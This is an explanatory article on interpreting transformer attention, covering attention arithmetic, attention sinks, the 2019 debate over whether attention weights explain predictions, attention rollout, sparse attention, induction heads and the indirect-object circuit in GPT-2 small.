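# Explaining transformer attention after training versus building locality into the architecture

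## How attention works, and what distributed and local mean

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, neural networks that move information between words by an operation called attention. Researchers can train a transformer in the usual way and explain its attention afterwards, or they can restrict the attention, or the connections that produce it, from the start so that there is less to explain. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the first approach post hoc and the second interpretability by design. They add that the second makes a model easier to analyse but not fully understandable.

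People often describe the choice as one between "distributed" and "local" models. Both words have several meanings, and a claim can be true under one meaning and false under another, so this section begins with the arithmetic of attention.

### From scores to weights

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("interpretability" may become "interpret" and "ability"). Each token receives a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates these vectors. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back, so the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens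 of thousands in large ones.

Each layer consists of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) and several attention heads that work in parallel. The MLP processes each position separately, and only the attention heads carry information from one position to another.

A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so produces a query, a key and a value for that token. The query encodes what the token's position should match, the key encodes what the position offers for matching, and the value holds the content that the head will move. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the whole operation is:

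Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with another's key. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides each result by the row's total, giving attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by V gives a weighted average of the values for each token. The output matrix then maps that average back into the residual stream.

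The d in the formula is the number of entries in a query or key, often 64 or 128. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, explains why the formula divides by the square root of d. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d. At d = 64, a typical unscaled score would be about 8 in magnitude, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight nearly 3,000 times the other. One token would get almost all the weight, and the training signal for the others would nearly vanish.

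Language models also need a mask, because a model learning to predict the next token must not see that token in advance. The mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get zero attention weight.

In the text "Anna lost her", with each word as one token, one head at the position of "her" might compute scaled scores of 2 for "Anna", 1 for "lost" and 0 for "her" itself. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Attention entropy measures how widely the weight spreads. Here it is about 1.2 bits, on a scale from 0 (all weight on one token) to 1.58 (equal weight on all three).

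Masking "Anna" changes the two remaining weights to 0.73 and 0.27. The weight on "lost" triples although its score stays the same, because each weight also depends on the scores of the other unmasked tokens. If "Anna" is unmasked and all three scores are set to zero, each token gets a weight of one third, so a score of zero does not produce a weight of zero. Ordinary softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero to a token with a finite score, so getting one requires a mask or a replacement for softmax.

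None of this arithmetic involves the values. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are mathematically separable. With a weight of 0.67 on "Anna", the head could move the information that Anna is a person, or that the word begins a sentence, and the attention pattern would look the same. If the value vector for "Anna" were close to zero, the head would move almost nothing from it, whatever the weight. However, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary evidence in *Progress on Attention* that training tends to couple where a head takes information from with what it takes.

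### Two ways of being distributed

Standard attention is distributed in one way because it is dense, meaning that every token gives some weight to every earlier token. In a context of 1,000 tokens, the entropy of these weights can reach about 10 bits. Some heads concentrate their weight, for example on the previous token or on the subject of a verb, but Barez and colleagues describe trained patterns as usually diffuse. The small weights are also hard to dismiss, since a thousand weights of 0.0005 add up to half of a head's total weight.

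The other sense of "distributed" concerns function. A single job may involve many heads and many directions in the residual stream, and a single head may take part in many jobs. Much of the thinking about this rests on superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has units to hold them. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's activations that corresponds to some property of the text.

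In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in a small network trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere with one another, but only slightly when features seldom occur together. The overlap also makes the network harder to interpret, because any one unit now responds to several unrelated features, which researchers call being polysemantic.

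How far this applies to large language models is less certain. Barez and colleagues describe superposition in these models as a hypothesis, and they point out that polysemantic units can arise even when a network has enough units to give every feature its own.

Attention heads raise the same problem. A toy model published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the web journal of interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic, had to fit five artificial "attentional features" into fewer than five heads, and its solutions resembled the geometry of the earlier toy networks. Jermyn and colleagues then looked for the effect in an 18-layer language model. They trained an interpretable stand-in for an attention layer twice, once allowing each learned feature to draw on several heads and once tying it to a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active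 features to match the other's accuracy, which they took as moderate evidence that real models spread attentional features across heads.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had identified as helping to measure the width of a line of text. To do this, the head attends from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from the second part of a split word to the first, and from the end of a year to its beginning (from "776" to "1" in 1776). The head attends strongly to the beginning of a year only for the years 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had revealed.

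### Attention sinks

Trained models often appear to concentrate their attention on a few positions instead of spreading it across the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B, a large model from Meta, goes to the marker that opens the text, which has no content of its own. Xiao and colleagues named such positions attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), although others had noticed them by 2019 and used names like "null attention".

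*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a very large weight but carries very little information. The first explanation it discusses is that the softmax makes the weights sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so the surplus weight goes to a token that contributes little, where it is harmless.

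Barbero and colleagues show this in one head of Gemma 7B, a Google model. The head responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. Of the value vectors they plotted, the marker's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head's output is very small by default and large after an apostrophe. They also argue that sinks more broadly keep the information from different tokens from blending too much over many layers. To support this, they changed a single word in a prompt (for example, "greatest" to "best") and found that the change disturbed the other tokens' vectors far more when they removed the opening marker.

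Discarding old tokens can harm a model's predictions if the sinks are among them. Researchers usually measure prediction quality with perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. Lower is better, and a model that gives every correct next token a probability of one quarter scores 4. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) recounts that perplexity spikes when the sink tokens drop out of a model's memory. Xiao and colleagues found that keeping the first four tokens restored performance, but keeping only one or two did not fully restore it. They suspected that the models had never seen a consistent first token in training and so had learned to use several. The three-token example suggests why the damage is so large. Removing the token that held 0.67 of the weight shifts that weight onto the others, so a head that had been nearly idle starts to write real content.

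### Five senses of "local"

The sentence "The keys on the hall table belong to Anna" is enough to tell the senses apart, if each word counts as one token.

*Positional locality* means that a token can attend only to tokens within a fixed distance. With a window of four tokens, "belong" can attend to "the", "hall", "table" and itself. It cannot attend directly to "keys", though information from "keys" may still reach it through other tokens over successive layers. The method Xiao and colleagues proposed for long texts is almost purely positional, since it keeps the sinks and a window of recent tokens and discards everything in between, regardless of content.

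*Block locality* means that training pushes a token to attend within its own phrase or other designated group. If "The keys on the hall table" is one block and "belong to Anna" is another, "table" may attend to "keys", which is four places back and outside the window just described, but "belong" should avoid "table", the word right before it. The boundary may also be soft, since a penalty during training only discourages links across it, whereas a mask blocks them entirely.

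*Edge sparsity* means that few token-to-token links are active, whatever their length. If "belong" puts all its attention weight on "keys", the head uses a single link at that position, and a reader can see where the verb gets its plural form. That link spans five places and crosses a block boundary, so it is not local under either of the previous definitions.

*Weight sparsity* means that most of the model's parameters are exactly zero. A unit might then read from 5 entries of the residual stream, where an ordinary one reads from 1,000. This limits the model's internal connections but doesn't directly determine which tokens attend to which. In the extreme case, a head whose query matrix is entirely zero gives every token a score of zero, so it spreads its attention as evenly as possible.

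A *localist unit* is a single unit that represents one nameable concept, such as a unit that is active only when the subject is plural. The opposite is a distributed representation, a pattern over many units that each help represent other concepts too. A model with dense attention can have localist units.

A design can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a model with a four-token window may still spread its attention weight over all four tokens and store its features in superposition. So evidence that one kind of locality makes a model easier to understand is not evidence that another kind does.

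### Testing what a model uses

Attention weights show where information could have come from. Researchers find out what a model depends on by changing something inside it and seeing how the output changes.

The simplest such test is ablation, which replaces a part's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the model performs. With attention, the result depends heavily on what the experimenter removes. Setting a sink's value vector to zero changes little because the vector was already close to zero, but removing the sink from the softmax shifts its weight to other tokens and can make the model's predictions much worse.

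Activation patching replaces a value inside a model with the corresponding value from a run on another input. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The key on the hall table" and saves one head's output. The researcher then runs the model on "The keys on the hall table", substitutes the saved output for that head's own, and lets the later layers recompute. The effect is the output measure before the change minus the same measure after it. If the model's score for "belong" exceeds its score for "belongs" by 3 before the change and by 1 after it, replacing that head's output has removed 2 of the 3 points for this pair of prompts.

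Researchers can combine many such tests to identify a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections that carries out a particular task. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour degrades without it, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when activations from a different input replace everything outside it. Small circuits seldom fully pass both tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits usually account for 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour. They miss the rest partly because models have redundant routes to the same answer.

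These tests concern faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches the model's actual computation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, or how convincing people find the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as one that persuades a judge who is weighing a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

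Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but no highlight would reflect how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness.

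One alternative they discuss is erasure, in which researchers delete the words that the explanation ranks highest and check that the decision changes, or delete the lowest-ranked words and check that it does not. Erasure assumes that each word contributes independently of the rest. They do not endorse this assumption, and the softmax gives a reason for caution, since deleting one token raises the weight of all the others. They also expect any explanation to fail somewhere because it simplifies the model, so they want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

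They hold models that are interpretable by design to the same standard. They say a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other, and their cautionary example is attention, which some researchers treated as inherently interpretable until others tested whether it was.

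## Reading attention weights as explanations

The easiest way to explain a trained model's attention is to treat the weights as the explanation. If a classifier calls a film review negative and gives most of its attention weight to "waste", this approach takes "waste" to be the reason. In the 2010s, many researchers presented their models this way, often with heatmaps that shaded the heavily weighted words. In 2019, three pairs of researchers examined whether such heatmaps are faithful.

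### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors according to its weights, and the model predicts from the average. The tasks included judging sentiment, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions.

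If attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of each word's importance. One is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the word's input vector changed slightly. Another is leave-one-out, the change in the output from deleting the word. Jain and Wallace compared how attention and these measures rank words, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. It averaged 0.48 to 0.84 with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

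That gap suggests much of the problem comes from the encoder. A BiLSTM's vector for "waste" contains information from the whole review, so the attention weight on that vector can't be attributed to the word alone.

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while holding the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 both times. Changing the weights did change the prediction in the main exception, hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis.

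Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the classifier's decision flipped. In models that attend to whole sentences, about 8 to 12% of documents had their decision flipped by zeroing the highest weight but not by zeroing a random one. In 84 to 90%, neither flipped it. This is only weak evidence against reading attention weights as explanations, because a document often repeats the information that supports a decision.

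Their stronger test removed items one after another until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder that mixes information between words, ranking by gradient beat ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it lost. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient. Jain and Wallace had found the same dependence on the encoder by a different method.

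Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, independently of the part of the model that computes them, and had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. An average review in their film dataset has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same output.

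Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair test needs a task on which attention matters and a baseline for ordinary variation. When they fixed the attention weights to be equal for all words, news-topic classifiers performed almost as well (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect, of 0.960 instead of 0.964 on one dataset), so they dropped the news datasets. Across eight training runs with different random seeds, attention stayed much the same on short film-review sentences but varied widely on notes of patients without diabetes, even with no adversary involved.

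Finally, they trained a complete adversary, a second model that had to match the first one's predictions while moving its attention away. It succeeded. On full film reviews it scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with attention that differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.69. But it could not move its attention as far as the text-by-text search had, at the same cost in changed predictions. To see whether the adversary's weights were as informative as the originals, they imposed various weights on a small network that sees each word in isolation. The F1 scores were:

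| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Small network's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the small network more than the weights the network learned itself, so they carry information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were mostly much worse, though on the anaemia notes the adversary had stayed closer to the original. But a model can reach the same predictions with quite different attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should caution anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in the weights.

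The exchange did not refute the correlation result, but the result is open to another objection. Neely and colleagues later argued, as Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) recount in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, that agreement between explanation methods proves little unless the correct explanation is known. Jain and Wallace had themselves warned against treating gradients as ground truth. The objection applies less to Serrano and Smith's removal tests, because these count changes in the model's decisions.

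### Why weights mislead in a transformer

A transformer has many heads in many layers, which makes its attention weights harder to interpret than those of the models of 2019. Even in a single head, a token with a large weight can contribute little if its value vector is short. For example, if a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 to a token whose value vector has length 2, the first contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the second a vector of length 0.4. The second token's contribution is five times as large, though it has a quarter of the weight.

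Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these products in BERT, a transformer in which words attend to both earlier and later words. BERT gives large weights to the marker separating two passages, which had puzzled earlier researchers. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker contributes little, because its vectors tend to be shortest where its weights are largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). Common words also have shorter vectors than rare ones but nearly the same weights, so a heatmap of the weights tends to overstate the contribution of words like "the".

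In models that attend only backwards, the problem is mostly the attention sink. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token received the largest weight in 76% of cases, counting each head at each position as one case. Taking the largest weight as the explanation would therefore usually pick out the first token. Yet *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token's value vector is typically three to ten times shorter than others in the same head, across five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families.

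Deleting the sink from every heatmap and trusting the rest would be premature. Mudarisov and colleagues also found that the sink's short value vector tends to point slightly away from the others, so it is not just noise around zero. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's contribution as a shared bias added to every token's output. Finding out what a sink does requires measuring its value vector in the head concerned.

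Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show that a word pushed a prediction down. Lopardo and colleagues compared attention with other explanations of a sentiment classifier's output on a text containing the words "questionable" and "popular". Two of the other methods showed that "questionable" pushed the prediction down. Attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, which none of the other methods did.

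Different attention weights can also produce the same head output. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Real value vectors have more entries, but the same thing can happen when a text is long enough relative to their size. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) concludes that infinitely many attention distributions can then lead to the same model output. The actual weights are still an accurate record of what the head computed, but some of the differences between two heatmaps may have no effect on the head's output.

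Attention weights become harder to interpret with depth because each position increasingly mixes information from other positions. In "The keys on the hall table belong to Anna", suppose that the position of "table" attends to "keys" in the first layer and picks up the information that the subject is plural. In the second layer, "belong" attends to "table" and picks up that information. The second-layer heatmap links "belong" to "table", so a reader might think that the model treated "table" as the subject, when it actually used information from "keys" that was stored at the position of "table".

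*Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) compares BERT's attention weights on 1,800 short texts with gradient-based estimates of how much each head's output depends on the vectors entering that head and on the original words. The weights closely matched the estimates for the entering vectors, with a correlation above 0.85 in 90% of heads. They matched the estimates for the original words less well as depth increased. The correlation was below 0.5 in most heads after only four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers.

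Gradients are an approximation, and their error may grow over many layers. But the same method agreed closely with attention within a single head, so approximation error probably doesn't explain the whole mismatch. Pascual and colleagues also found that BERT's early layers attend mostly to earlier words and its later layers mostly to later ones, yet the later layers draw fairly evenly on the original words from both sides. Mixing explains this well, because the vectors of the later words already contain information from the earlier ones.

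Despite the mixing, heads that attended within one of the two passages did collect information from that passage up to about the fourth layer, because the layers below had also attended mostly within it. This is encouraging for models that penalise attention across blocks, provided the penalty applies in every layer.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to repair the heatmap by tracing the weights back to the words. Their method, attention rollout, first averages the weights of all heads in a layer. It then allows for the residual stream, through which each position keeps its own earlier content, by replacing the averaged weights W with

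A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix, so half of each position's weight goes to itself. Multiplying these adjusted matrices layer by layer adds up all the paths from a word to a later position.

Take just the words "keys", "table" and "belong". In the first layer, "table" gives 0.8 of its weight to "keys" and 0.2 to itself, while "belong" gives 0.6 to "keys" and 0.2 each to "table" and itself. In the second layer, "belong" gives 0.8 to "table" and 0.1 to each of the others. The adjusted weights are:

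| Layer and position | "keys" | "table" | "belong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "keys" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "table" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "belong" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, "belong" | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

The share of "keys" in the final vector for "belong" is 0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.375. The share of "table" is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.295, and the share of "belong" itself is 0.33. The raw second-layer weight on "table" was eight times the weight on "keys", but "keys" has the larger share under rollout.

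Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded the effect on the prediction. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the final layer's raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. This large gain comes from one small model, one task and one measure of importance. When they measured importance with gradients instead, the correlation rose only from 0.46 to 0.54, and on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT trained here to classify sentiment, it rose only from 0.09 to 0.13.

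Rollout ignores the value vectors, so "keys" would keep its 0.375 even if its value vectors were almost zero. It also ignores what the MLPs do to the mixed content and fixes the residual share at one half in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema point out that rollout also favours the start of the text in models that attend only backwards. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there, and with an attention sink at that token the share soon becomes very large. They recommend correcting for this before applying rollout to such models, which include most current language models.

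### Whether sparser attention gives better explanations

Training a model to use only a few attention weights might make its heatmap easier to read than one with hundreds of small weights. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, using BiLSTMs and small two-layer transformers on three text-classification datasets. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero, and compared attention with gradient-based importance, both for the original words and for the hidden vectors that the attention averages.

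In the transformer trained on film reviews, sparsemax raised the correlation between attention weights and the importance of the hidden vectors from 0.76 to 0.92, but lowered the correlation with the importance of the words from 0.67 to 0.44. The increase for hidden vectors appeared in nearly every model and dataset. The decrease for words was less consistent, and in one BiLSTM that correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.45.

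The hidden vectors were still mixtures of many input words. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the input words influence each vector, on a scale where 0 means a single word and 1 means all words equally. The film-review transformer scored 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. A sparse heatmap therefore showed more clearly which positions the model used, but it was often a worse guide to which words mattered. Meister and colleagues suspect that a model pushed to attend to few positions spreads its information differently among them. They also acknowledge that Treviso and Martins (2020) had found sparse attention helpful by another measure.

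Even with built-in sparsity, then, having few links in one layer is not enough to explain a prediction. If "belong" attends only to "table", the link is easy to see, but it explains the prediction only if the reader also knows what information the representation of "table" already contained from other words. Sparsity throughout the network might make this traceable, since a reader could follow the few links back layer by layer. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives a toy example, a model that adds two-digit numbers by attending first to the matching digits and then, only when needed, to the carried one. Meister and colleagues' result is a good reason to test how any such model's predictions depend on its inputs, not just count its links.

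### Costs and current use

Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, because the model computes them anyway. A gradient needs one extra backward pass, and leave-one-out on a 179-token review needs 179 extra runs. But the weights are hard to read. BERT's standard version has 144 heads, which produce about 4.6 million weights for that one review, and averaging them discards the differences between heads.

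Needing little computation is also less of an advantage for attention weights than it seems, since gradients need little too. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why attention should be used to rank input words when other methods exist for that purpose, and there is no very good reason to do so. But attention weights also describe which positions a particular head reads from, which a ranking of words leaves out, and Pascual and colleagues' results suggest that they describe this well.

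Researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly use attention within these limits. Barez and colleagues treat the 2019 dispute as part of the field's history, and the methods they survey for language models now centre on features, circuits and causal tests. Rollout is still used elsewhere. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to image classifiers and warns that it does not distinguish evidence for one class from evidence for another. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" only for what the rollout calculation propagates, not for what happens to the model's hidden vectors.

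Attention can also be useful without explaining a model's behavior. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the strength of attention sinks to help detect when a model is making things up. Such a detector only has to be right often enough, whether or not the sinks cause the errors. An attention map is at best a source of hypotheses about causes, which researchers then have to test by ablation or activation patching.

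## Tracing tasks to particular attention heads after training

Researchers have used ablation and patching to trace some tasks to a few attention heads in trained models. The simplest case is a pair of heads that continues a repeated sequence, and the same pair is part of larger circuits.

### Induction heads

Suppose a model has read A B C A B, where each letter stands for some token. If the pattern repeats, the next token is C. Transformers can work this out with two heads in different layers:

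1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The position of C now holds the information that B came just before.
2. At the second B, a head in a later layer produces a query that matches positions preceded by B. The key at C fits, so the head attends to C.
3. The same head's value and output matrices copy C to the position of the second B, which raises the model's score for C as the next token.

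Researchers call the later head an induction head. A standard one-layer model cannot form one, because the key at C has to contain information about B, and only an earlier attention layer can put it there. The rule works for any tokens A, B and C. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier match and raises that token's score. A heatmap of the head would show the link from the second B to C but not the earlier head that made the match possible.

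Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads produce most of what they call in-context learning, a model's ability to predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. They compared the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens throughout the training of 34 transformers. In models with more than one layer, the improvement between these positions jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor the jump. At 0.4 nats, the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The new behaviour also made some predictions worse, such as the first "Mrs Potter" in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, because until then "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs".

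Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because of a common cause, such as a general ability to combine heads across layers. To test this, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key, which meant induction heads no longer needed a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models then did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The team also ablated heads in small models and found that, in those without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

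The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 training snapshots of each. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found induction heads that also matched words across English, French and German, so these heads can do more than copy literally. But larger models have room for other combinations of heads, which may form at the same time as induction heads. Induction heads very probably contribute to in-context learning in large models, but whether they account for most of it remains open.

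Later work has examined why the heads appear when they do. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the training time before induction heads appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples that time.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a less artificial task in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. One way to do this is to find the names, discard any that appears twice and output the remaining one.

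Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before the softmax. It averaged 3.56 over many such sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. They attributed most of this to 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Main attention in the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
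| Previous-token | 2 | From "went" to the first "John" | Mark "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | Send a similar signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
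| Name mover | 3 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Varies, mostly from the final "to" to the names | Supply a name when the name movers are missing |

The induction heads do something unusual here. They help to locate the repeated name, and the model does not go on to predict "went".

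To find these heads, Wang and colleagues developed path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output and lets everything after it change, so it cannot separate a head that writes the answer from one that merely influences a later head. Path patching isolates the direct connection from one head to a chosen receiver, which can be the final output or the query, key or value of a later head:

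1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names ("When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to"), and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give one head its output from the other version. Hold every other head at its original output, let the MLPs recompute, and record what arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

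The search started at the output and worked backwards. With the final output as the receiver, patching three heads, the name movers, caused a large drop in the logit difference, and patching two others, the negative name movers, caused a large rise. With the name movers' queries as the receiver, patching identified four S-inhibition heads. Tracing the values of those heads led to duplicate-token and induction heads, and tracing the keys of the induction heads led to the previous-token heads.

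Path patching shows that a head matters but not what it does, so Wang and colleagues tested each proposed function separately. For example, they passed the vectors of names through the name movers' value and output matrices. The input name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They also examined what the S-inhibition heads send. By patching in outputs from altered sentences, they separated information about which name is repeated from information about where it first appeared. A sum of the two effects fits the results well, with position contributing 2.31 to the logit difference and identity 0.99. The heads therefore mostly send the name's position rather than its identity. Attention maps could not have revealed this, because it concerns the content the heads move.

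### How much the circuit explains

To test the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average and left the MLPs unchanged. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still omit heads that the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then checking that the two still performed alike. The two did perform alike when the removed heads were random sets or whole classes. But when Wang and colleagues picked heads one at a time to make the two perform differently, they found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain most of them.

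Minimality requires each head to make a difference when some set of other heads is removed. All 26 heads passed, each with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some passed narrowly. One backup head changed the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

The completeness result is the most worrying of the three because a simpler circuit, with only 13 of the heads, was about as faithful as the full one. A high faithfulness score is therefore poor evidence that researchers have found everything. The account also leaves out what the MLPs contribute, even though removing all of them after the first layer made the model favour the wrong name. Later work using learned features has revised parts of the account.

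The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

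This circuit's 87% is above the 60 to 80% that Barez and colleagues give as typical. They cite no source for that range, and studies measure "explained" differently, so the range is best treated as a rule of thumb.

### Backup heads and redundant routes

Removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, although Wang and colleagues had expected the task to fail. Other heads, which had contributed little until then, supplied the name, and one of the negative name movers began to help. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so favors networks with backups, but they did not test this.

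Backup heads undermine the usual interpretation of ablations. If performance drops only slightly when a head is ablated, the head may do little, or it may do a lot but have a backup that takes over. The ablation also changes the circuit, so researchers end up measuring a slightly different model from the one they wanted to explain.

The intact model also has redundant routes. The information that "John" is a repeat reaches the second "John" directly through the duplicate-token heads, and indirectly, via "went", through the previous-token and induction heads. Because one route explains much of the behaviour, researchers can easily stop searching before they find the other.

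Dense attention makes the search harder because even a small weight may matter. One of the four induction heads gives "went" a weight of less than 0.1, yet path patching identified the head as part of the circuit. Removing small weights from a heatmap would have hidden it. Each head also reads a residual stream that all earlier layers have written to. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, or links from one head or MLP to a later one. Retraining a model to attend to fewer tokens can make its circuits smaller.

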